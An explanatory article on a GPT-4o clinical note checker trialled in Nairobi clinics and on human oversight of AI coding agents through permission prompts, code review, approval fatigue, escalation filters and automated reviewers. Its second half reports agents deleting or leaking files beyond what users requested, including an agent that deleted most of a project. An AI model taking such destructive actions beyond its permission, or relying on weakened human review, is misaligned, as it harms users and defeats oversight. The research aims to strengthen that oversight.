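AI Consult is software that checks a clinician's notes for mistakes during the visit. Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built it into its electronic medical record. Two large studies in those clinics compared clinicians who had the tool with colleagues who did not. In the first, physicians who reviewed the notes found fewer errors by clinicians who had the tool. The second followed patients for 14 days and found no significant difference between the two groups in how many patients had a treatment failure.

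Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor present. Clinical officers study for three years and then complete a year's internship. The officer types notes into the record during the visit. A check starts whenever the officer finishes one of the main fields (the patient's complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication) and moves to another, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). The software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, OpenAI's large language model, with instructions that describe Penda's clinics, summarise local guidelines and give examples of each grade of warning. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

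Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a ringing bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer makes every decision and may leave a red warning unresolved.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinic visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer, thought he had a cold. The tool showed a yellow warning about his raised heart rate and suggested checking his heart. Njeri listened, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri finds about half of the tool's recommendations helpful.

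### Why Penda replaced the button

The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, ran only when a clinician pressed a button. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Some of the clinicians they interviewed pressed the button only for complex or unclear cases, so they had no reason to use it when they were confident but wrong.

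*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 visits in which a clinician had used the button to ask the model for advice. In 62% of these visits, the clinician did not change the notes in response. The reviewers judged that 7.8% of the model's responses contained potentially harmful advice, most often about medication, but follow-up found no patient who had been harmed. Clinicians followed 58% of the potentially harmful advice, at least in part, but only 22% of the helpful advice.

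This apparent case of severe automation bias may have a more mundane explanation. When the researchers re-examined the responses that reviewers had classed as major safety concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who does nothing counts as following such advice, whereas following helpful advice means changing the plan.

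Penda's own staff had earlier audited 100 responses and rated none unsafe. If 7.8% were harmful, they should have found about eight, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs in the background on every visit. Korom and colleagues describe several problems that Penda found in testing and early use:

| Problem | Change |
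|---|---|
| Checks ran when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had explained the plan and was reluctant to take it back | A check runs as soon as the clinician leaves a field |
| Acknowledging a red warning started a new check on a half-written note, which could produce another red warning | Acknowledging a warning no longer starts a check |
| Gaps in the patient's history set off too many red warnings | The threshold for history is more lenient, but missing vital signs still produce a red warning |
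| Clinicians waited after each field in case a warning was coming | A green tick shows that the check has finished |
| Responses slowed down when many clinicians used the tool at once | Engineers rewrote the code, and the average response now takes under three seconds |

Penda discovered the slow responses only by watching clinicians work at every clinic after the launch. A test of GPT-4o's medical knowledge would not have revealed any of these problems. The green tick also avoids an ambiguity in the Copenhagen trial, where dispatchers could not tell whether a silent system was working or down.

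### Getting clinicians to act on the warnings

Penda gave the new version to half of its clinicians. For the rest, the software ran in "shadow mode", which recorded the warnings without showing them. Managers compared the two groups by their "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one field's final check was still red. After a month, the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the warnings. Penda reviewed the red warnings and thought they were generally sound, so it set out to change how clinicians responded to them.

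Korom and colleagues call this effort "active deployment". Branch managers and a respected clinician at each clinic, known as a peer champion, explained the tool's strengths and limits and coached colleagues one to one. Training sessions covered real visits in which a red warning had led to better care. Managers sent each clinician their left-in-red rate and its rank among their peers' rates, and recognized those who used the tool well. Coaches also asked clinicians to type their notes during the visit. Some had been writing them later, when the patient might already have collected the medicine.

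The left-in-red rate among clinicians with the tool fell from 35–40% to 20%, while the shadow group stayed at about 40%. Toward the end of the study, the clinicians who left the most warnings unresolved began leaving more of them unresolved again. Because the model does the grading, a clinician under pressure to improve the rate could learn to write notes that the model grades well without treating patients any better, so the study needed independent judges.

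### Fewer errors in the notes

The study ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025 and covered 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. Penda randomly assigned half of the clinicians at each clinic to the tool. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, though its two groups add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They read the notes, test results, diagnosis and treatment plan, and scored four aspects of care from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The main results come from the period after 1 March, when active deployment began:

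| Type of error | Reduction, main period (95% interval) | Number needed to treat | Reduction, first month (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22 to 41) | 11.3 | 17% (5 to 27) |
| Investigations | 10% (1 to 19) | 27.8 | 14% (3 to 24) |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7 to 24) | 18.1 | 6% (−6 to 17) |
| Treatment | 13% (7 to 18) | 13.9 | 4% (−3 to 11) |

The number needed to treat is the number of visits in which clinicians must have the tool to prevent one error. It equals 1 divided by the absolute reduction in the error rate, so the figure of 13.9 for treatment errors implies a fall of 7.2 percentage points. If that is a 12.7% relative reduction, clinicians without the tool made treatment errors in about 57% of visits, so the physicians were evidently applying a demanding standard.

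When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement). Because the physicians did not know which clinicians had the tool, their disagreement is more likely to have hidden part of a real difference than to have created a false one.

A more important limitation is that the panel saw only the written record. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool typically wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. Some of the apparent errors among clinicians without the tool may have been steps they took but did not record. This could explain part of the large reduction in history-taking errors. It explains the reduction in treatment errors less well, because the panel also found fewer inappropriate prescriptions among clinicians with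 the tool.

The improvement came with longer visits. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the difference was largest in visits that triggered many checks. In a clinic with a queue, longer visits leave less time for other patients, and scoring each visit separately does not measure that effect.

OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians on the panel, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the paper's 18 authors worked at OpenAI, and most of the others worked for Penda. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much either company's interests could have influenced the result, but an independent trial was still needed.

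### How much was due to the implementation

Reductions in history, diagnosis and treatment errors were two to three times as large in the main period as in the first month. Korom and colleagues report that the model did not change between the periods, and they treat the difference as evidence for active deployment.

The comparison between the periods supports the broad claim that implementation mattered, but only weakly. The difference, calculated from the published intervals, is of borderline statistical significance for history-taking and treatment, and not significant for diagnosis. For investigations, the reduction was slightly larger in the first month. Penda was also speeding up the software and revising the model's instructions during that month, while clinicians were getting used to the tool. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the coaching from that of the software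 repairs. To do that, Penda would have had to introduce the coaching at only some clinics.

One death in the first month was that of an infant who came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The software produced several red warnings that recommended reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen, advice that would have been marked correct in a test of the model. At that stage red warnings did not reliably appear on the screen, and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw these.

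### The trial of patient outcomes

The second study began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in Nature Medicine in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

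The cluster-randomised trial assigned clinicians to groups at random, and each patient belonged to the group of the clinician they saw. It enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Treatment failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases qualified.

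Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but the raw count was slightly higher with the tool.

The reversal is possible because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. Zimmerman contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while Pipeline contributed 90 and 585. If failures are more common at some clinics than others, a raw comparison partly reflects differences between clinics. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but neither figure is good evidence of a difference between the groups.

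The same physicians also reviewed the notes of 2,000 visits. Clinicians with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each, which agrees with the first study. The trial found no significant improvement on more specific measures, such as antibiotics for fever or the treatment of high blood pressure, though some of these groups were small. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, which more than covered the 4 cents the model cost to run.

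Clinicians still did not follow much of the advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians judged the clinician's decision about the advice unjustified in 72% of the cases.

### Why a rare outcome needs so many patients

At a failure rate of 2%, a group of 4,650 patients will have about 93 failures. Chance alone moves that count by about 10 in either direction, and the difference between two such groups by about 14. A tool that prevented 10 or 15 failures would be a real benefit to patients, but the reduction would be hard to distinguish from chance.

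A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the rates without and with the tool:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 reflects the usual choices of a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Because the difference between the rates is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many patients. Applied to Penda's clinics, the formula gives:

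| Effect to detect | Rate without and with the tool | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment errors fall as in the first study | 57% and 49% | 750 |
| Treatment failures fall by half | 2.0% and 1.0% | 2,300 |
| Treatment failures fall by a quarter | 2.0% and 1.5% | 10,800 |
| Hospitalisations and deaths fall by a quarter | 0.37% and 0.27% | 60,000 |

A real trial needs more than this, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results and some patients drop out. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for both and aimed for 9,000 patients, enough to detect a halving of treatment failures. They attribute the trial's limited precision partly to a lower failure rate than expected, but the control group's 2.0% rate matched their plan. They were optimistic in assuming that a tool giving optional advice might prevent half of all failures.

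The researchers considered extending the trial to test whether the assistant reduced hospitalisations and deaths. Simulations indicated that this would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided against it. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR the number was about 139,000.

### How both results can be right

The first study used a process measure, whether clinicians did what experts think they should, while the trial's main result is a patient outcome. Many people with an infection or a rash recover whether or not the clinician chose the best treatment, as Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The figures from the two studies support this, since physicians found treatment errors in more than half of visits without the tool,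 but treatment failed for only 2% of patients.

If treatment failures fell by 12.7%, as treatment errors did in the first study, the failure rate would drop from 2.0% to about 1.75%, or 2.5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The trial's interval runs from 13 fewer to 1 more per 1,000, so it is compatible with both that benefit and no benefit. Detecting a reduction that small would take about 45,000 patients in each group, nearly ten times as many as the trial had.

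The trial also differed from the first study in adding no incentives for clinicians to use the tool, so they may have felt less pressure than clinicians in the first study, which had better results. Many clinicians in the trial's control group had probably used a version of AI Consult before the trial, and if they had learned from it, the two groups would have been more alike.

Patients' reports are not necessarily a better guide than experts' opinions. In the first study, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better after eight days, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians did not. The difference was not significant, and about 60% of patients did not answer. Patients who received inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those whose medicine was all appropriate (12.3%), perhaps because some patients who want an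 antibiotic for a cold are satisfied when they get one, even if it is inappropriate.

Researchers can also check clinicians' decisions against evidence beyond the notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used on-site doctors and laboratory tests to evaluate similar support at two clinics in Nigeria.

### Harms too rare to appear in a trial

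The trial's reviewers attributed none of its 33 hospitalisations and deaths to the tool. But when an event does not occur among n patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, which for 4,693 patients is 1 in 1,600. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so the trial cannot rule out as many as 250 serious harms a year from the tool. Nothing suggests the number is near that high, and the tool may prevent more harm than it causes, but only continued monitoring could settle this. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit, so there was no regulatory review to require monitoring.

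In the first study, physicians still found a treatment error in 34% of the visits where the last treatment check showed a green tick. A clinician who takes the tick as approval might skip a second look that would have caught the error. Neither study measured whether this happened, and the reviews of red warnings could not detect it.

### Loss of skill

Both studies compared clinicians with and without the tool, but neither took the tool away afterward to see how well people worked without it. In the first study, the share of visits in which the first check of any field came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, and did not fall in the shadow group. Korom and colleagues see this as learning. It might also mean that clinicians had worked out how to write notes the model would pass, and it is weak evidence of what they would do after a year of relying on the tool.

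The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study in The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It counted only the colonoscopies they did without AI. In the three months before their centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months afterward, they did so in 22.4% of 648 procedures. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of skill loss in its search.

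A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients. But the study compared two periods without randomisation, so changes in the kinds of patients who had unassisted procedures, or other trends, could have contributed to the fall.

A Norwegian trial, by contrast, found no significant difference in either experienced or inexperienced doctors' polyp detection between the periods before and after they used AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell back to 36.3% without it.

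Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Both findings would hold if AI makes people less attentive while they are used to having it, and the effect wears off after they stop using it. Or the Polish fall may have had another cause. In the Norwegian trial, the inexperienced doctors gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have masked a loss. This is less of a concern for the experienced doctors, whose adjusted results make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

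It is hard to say which result applies better to Penda. In colonoscopy, the AI marks a growth while the doctor is still looking for it. AI Consult responds only after clinicians have written something down, so they have to form a judgement first, which may protect their skill. They may also rush that first attempt because they know the software will check it. Penda could find out fairly easily by randomly assigning some clinicians to shadow mode for a few weeks and having physicians rate their notes.

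## Human review of AI coding agents

In Penda's clinics, an AI system checks a person's work, whereas software developers who use coding agents check an AI system's work. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading and editing files, running commands and testing programs, often on the developer's own computer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used examples. The developer describes a task, and the agent may take hundreds of steps to complete it.

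A person can check the agent at two points. While it is running, the agent can pause to ask for permission, for example to delete a file or install software. After it finishes, someone can review the code, usually as a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or send back. A safety case for a coding agent is likely to rely on both checks, and therefore on people doing them just as well the hundredth time as the first.

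### What a person can see at each check

| | Approving an action | Reviewing the code |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | During the task, before the action happens | After the agent has finished |
| What the person sees | The command or tool, sometimes with a short description | Each changed line beside the old version, and often test results |
| What is hard to see | What the command will change, and how it relates to earlier steps | Anything the agent did that left no trace in the code, such as reading a password file |

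Permission prompts can be hard to interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one from Codex, which the researchers had asked to replace a word in a file outside the project folder. The prompt displayed a dense script that combined an error check, an editing command and a search. The user had to work out from the script that it would only change one word in one file. Short commands can be even harder to interpret, because a command that runs a setup script does not show what the script contains.

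Even a clear approval prompt may leave out the reason to refuse. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but the prompt doesn't show that the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

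Developers who carefully review their agents' code do not seem to be more careful when approving their agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that chance could easily explain. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited their agents' actions, so if a developer approves a harmful action, it may never be noticed later.

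Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. The data are self-reported, and a quick approval can be sensible when the command is familiar and harmless.

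Users also can't assume that every action produces a prompt. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. When Claude was set to "Needs approval", the software sometimes let a model approve an action, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user. The absence of a prompt is therefore ambiguous, as the absence of an alert was for Copenhagen's dispatchers.

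### How agents came to damage files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about coding agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had a flaw that could let this happen. The harm was confirmed in 158 of them. The researchers assigned each report one or more causes. The model contributed to 168, for example by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. The harness, the program that carries out the model's commands and enforces limits on them, contributed to 218. User review contributed to 105.

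The model was not among the causes in the other 122 reports, so a model with a better score on a coding benchmark would not obviously have prevented the problems they describe.

In 80 of the 105 reports that involved user review, the user had let the agent act without asking, which developers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. A few reports involved both. Zhong and colleagues attribute the use of YOLO mode to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In one case, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

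People post about disasters but rarely about approval prompts that led them to reject an action. The collection therefore shows how approval fails but provides little evidence of how often it fails or how much harm it prevents.

### Approval of agents' code rises with experience

Code review leaves a better record, because open-source projects carry it out in public. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, used data from GitHub, a site where developers share code, to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. Their 11,429 reviews date from the first seven months of 2025. The researchers put each person's reviews in order and compared the earliest tenth with the latest:

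| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Between the two extremes, approval rose by 14.5 percentage points and comments fell by 22%. When the researchers split each reviewer's history in half, approval rose by 6.7 points, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

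In January, reviewers on the same projects approved 37.8% of human-written pull requests and 30.7% of those from agents. By June, the approval rate for human-written pull requests had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 percentage points below the rate for agents.

The pattern looks like habituation, which may also explain why Copenhagen's dispatchers responded so little to alerts. But approval would also rise if the agents had improved, or if reviewers had learned from experience that the code was usually good. Yu and colleagues tested several alternatives:

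- **Easier work.** The typical pull request did not get smaller, so reviewers were probably not just seeing simpler changes.
- **General leniency.** Approval of human-written code fell, which counts against this. However, if agents took over the routine changes, people may have been left with the harder ones.
- **Better agents.** If the software had improved over the year, approval should have followed the calendar. In a statistical model, a reviewer's experience predicted approval and the date hardly did.

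The last test only weakly separates the effect of a reviewer's experience from the effect of the date, because the two increase together and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews. Agents' work could also improve as a reviewer gains experience, because maintainers learn which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation mainly because comments declined as approval rose. They reason that reviewers with justified trust would approve more but keep inspecting as closely. This reasoning is doubtful because reviewers usually comment on problems they find, and better code has fewer problems. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality and acknowledge that they cannot rule out that it improved. Their data show that reviewers approved more and wrote less, but not that they missed more faults. Showing that would require counting defects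 in approved code, or planting known errors and checking which ones reviewers find.

### A planted command

Anthropic has run a test with planted errors, but on permission prompts, not code review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate is poor evidence of carelessness, because most commands are safe. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans, but people often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which is seldom a reason to refuse a single command.

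The experiment is more informative. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that it would never actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

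This fall is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in these studies. Improvements in the agents cannot explain it, because the experimenters supplied the command. Justified trust does not explain it well either, since anyone who read the command could have seen the danger.

The exact figures may not apply to developers at work. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and they may have guessed that nothing bad could happen in a test environment. Anthropic does not report whether the timing of the command was randomized, so the people who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked through them quickly from the start. The company also published the result to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated reviewer.

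Usage data released by Anthropic in February 2026 suggest that experienced users change how they supervise an agent rather than stop supervising it. New users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, a summary of the same research, reports that this rose to more than 40% for users with at least 750 sessions, and that interruptions rose with experience from 5% of turns to about 9%.

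These users may be giving up approval of each step to watch the work as a whole and intervene when it goes wrong. But interruptions could also have risen partly because users who turn off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing a request, so they have to interrupt it. In a text The Greek Courier republished as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic also noted that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may just have been adjusting it to their preferences.

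Other research confirms that developers actively supervise agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes supervision that starts when developers configure the agent and plan the task. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2% of turns and objected to its work after about 46% of their prompts. But most interventions are meant to get the program the developer wants. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

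### Why asking more often can make an agent less safe

If reviewers tire, a system that asks them about more actions may stop fewer harmful ones. Suppose a filter decides which actions to escalate, meaning to put before a person. It escalates n actions, of which h(n) are harmful, and the reviewer catches a share d(n) of the harmful ones. The number stopped is then:

harmful actions stopped = h(n) × d(n)

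As n grows, h(n) grows more and more slowly, because a reasonable filter escalates the most suspicious actions first. Meanwhile, d(n) falls as the reviewer tires. The total starts to drop when d(n) shrinks by a larger proportion than h(n) grows.

The following illustration uses invented numbers. An agent takes 400 actions in a day, and 20 of them are harmful.

| Actions escalated, n | Harmful ones among them, h(n) | Share the reviewer catches, d(n) | Harmful actions stopped |
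|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 90% | 7.2 |
| 50 | 14 | 80% | 11.2 |
| 100 | 17 | 60% | 10.2 |
| 200 | 19 | 40% | 7.6 |
| 400 | 20 | 25% | 5.0 |

The best of these settings escalates 50 actions. At 100, the reviewer sees 21% more harmful actions but catches a 25% smaller share of them, and so stops one fewer. Escalating every action is worse than escalating only 20.

The formula implicitly assumes that additional routine prompts come before some of the dangerous ones. This happens because prompts arrive as the agent works. An extra prompt can make a reviewer miss a later dangerous command, but not one they have already refused. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 prompts, which gives a rough idea of the effect's size. At those rates, a stricter filter that moved every dangerous command from the early part of the session to the late part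 would have to escalate 17 ÷ 5 = 3.4 times as many dangerous commands for reviewers to catch the same number.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, makes the general argument and tests it with a simulated reviewer. No human reviewers took part. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a fixed capacity. After that, its reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. Turan applied this to 125 sample actions that a language model and a set of rules had scored for risk:

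| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan says that the peak follows from the assumed fatigue, and proposes a study with real people to measure it. In the model, the reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even when fresh. The sample is also unusual, because Turan thought two-thirds of its actions needed approval or blocking. In ordinary work, a much larger share of the extra prompts would concern harmless actions.

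More escalation can therefore be less safe, but the argument doesn't show that any particular team has passed the peak. If d(n) falls slowly, asking more often still helps. A team would have to measure d(n) for its own reviewers to know whether it has passed the peak.

### When people write the rules themselves

One way to reduce prompts is to let people make some decisions in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in a preregistered experiment, with the main measures and analyses fixed before the data came in. The participants did not work in software, and the tasks involved email, travel and shopping instead of code.

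Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks. The other seven were overreach, actions beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model approved eight routine actions and referred the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. The third group wrote rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

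| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants (113 in total) | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% interval, 8 to 32). The difference between the rules and the model's review was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

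The rules had little effect because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Most decisions therefore came back to them as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach. The approval rates are not fully comparable, since this group saw a prompt only where someone had chosen "ask". But the share of overreach blocked, which covers every action, shows the same pattern.

Some of these approvals were probably what people wanted. For example, everyone in the rules group who got a prompt to let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight approved it. But participants also approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

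Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the study took about 11 minutes and the rules group saw fewer prompts than the group that approved everything. The experiment cannot identify the cause, but it suggests that reducing the number of prompts is not enough to improve people's decisions about the rest. Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

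Yan proposes that software could learn from repeated approvals and suggest a narrower rule, such as always allowing messages to one recipient. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that scrutiny depended on time pressure as well as on trust and the risk of the action. Repeated approvals may therefore reflect haste, and a tool that turned them into a rule would make that lapse in scrutiny permanent. Under Yan's proposal, the software would at least ask the user to confirm the rule.

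### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies build and deploy agents damages the oversight that agents depend on. They sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's ironies of automation to agents, which produce plans, commands and code faster than anyone can read them. Overseers fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Over time, they do less of the work themselves and lose the skill needed to judge it.

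They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train models on them, tired reviewers will reward whatever is easy to approve. Later models may then produce confident summaries that are pleasant to skim, making careful review even less likely.

This is a position paper with no new experiment, and the evidence for the steps in its argument is uneven. The planted commands support the claim that attention declines within a session. The claim about lost skill relies mostly on studies of people who use AI to do a task, and even among these, the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies had different results. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential problem and do not demonstrate it.

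They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they come. They partly accept the objection that better tools will solve the problem, but point out that no screen design can make up for a shift that is too long or a reviewer who lacks the expertise.

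The remedies are therefore partly technical and partly organisational. Developers could make reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, group related changes into one review, or let software check whatever does not need human judgement. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, have them do some work without AI to stay in practice, and choose reviewers who do not gain from a quick approval.

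In a 2026 study, Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to decide whether to approve 12 requests each from an agent, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. This fell to 43.3% when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it added the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. When a final version organised the same facts into a statement of what the action would do, the rate fell to 24.2%.

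The gain from adding information is large, but the further gain from organising it could be due to chance. Better decisions also took longer, typically 33 seconds with the final version compared with 16 with the conventional prompt, which would add almost half an hour to a day with 100 prompts. Twelve decisions are too few to show whether people would still read the longer prompts after a month, and people are probably more alert when every second request is unsafe than they are in real work.

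Reviewing an agent's changes in a batch works best if users can still undo them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The user must still approve access to sensitive files beforehand, because a leak can't be undone. In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive effects, the agents detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the harmful changes remained in the separate area, so safety depended on the user spotting them in the final review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and needed less user involvement.

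Automated review has gone furthest in practice. In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for individual and team customers. A separate model judges each action that could do real damage and blocks it if it looks dangerous. It blocked 89% of the planted commands, most of which testers had approved. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic still advises users to review changes to high-stakes infrastructure themselves, and said auto mode does not replace careful human review.

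In auto mode, people no longer approve most of the agent's actions and are left to review the finished code. Anyone who relies on this mode therefore has more reason to keep a log of the agent's actions. Only a fifth of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues kept one.

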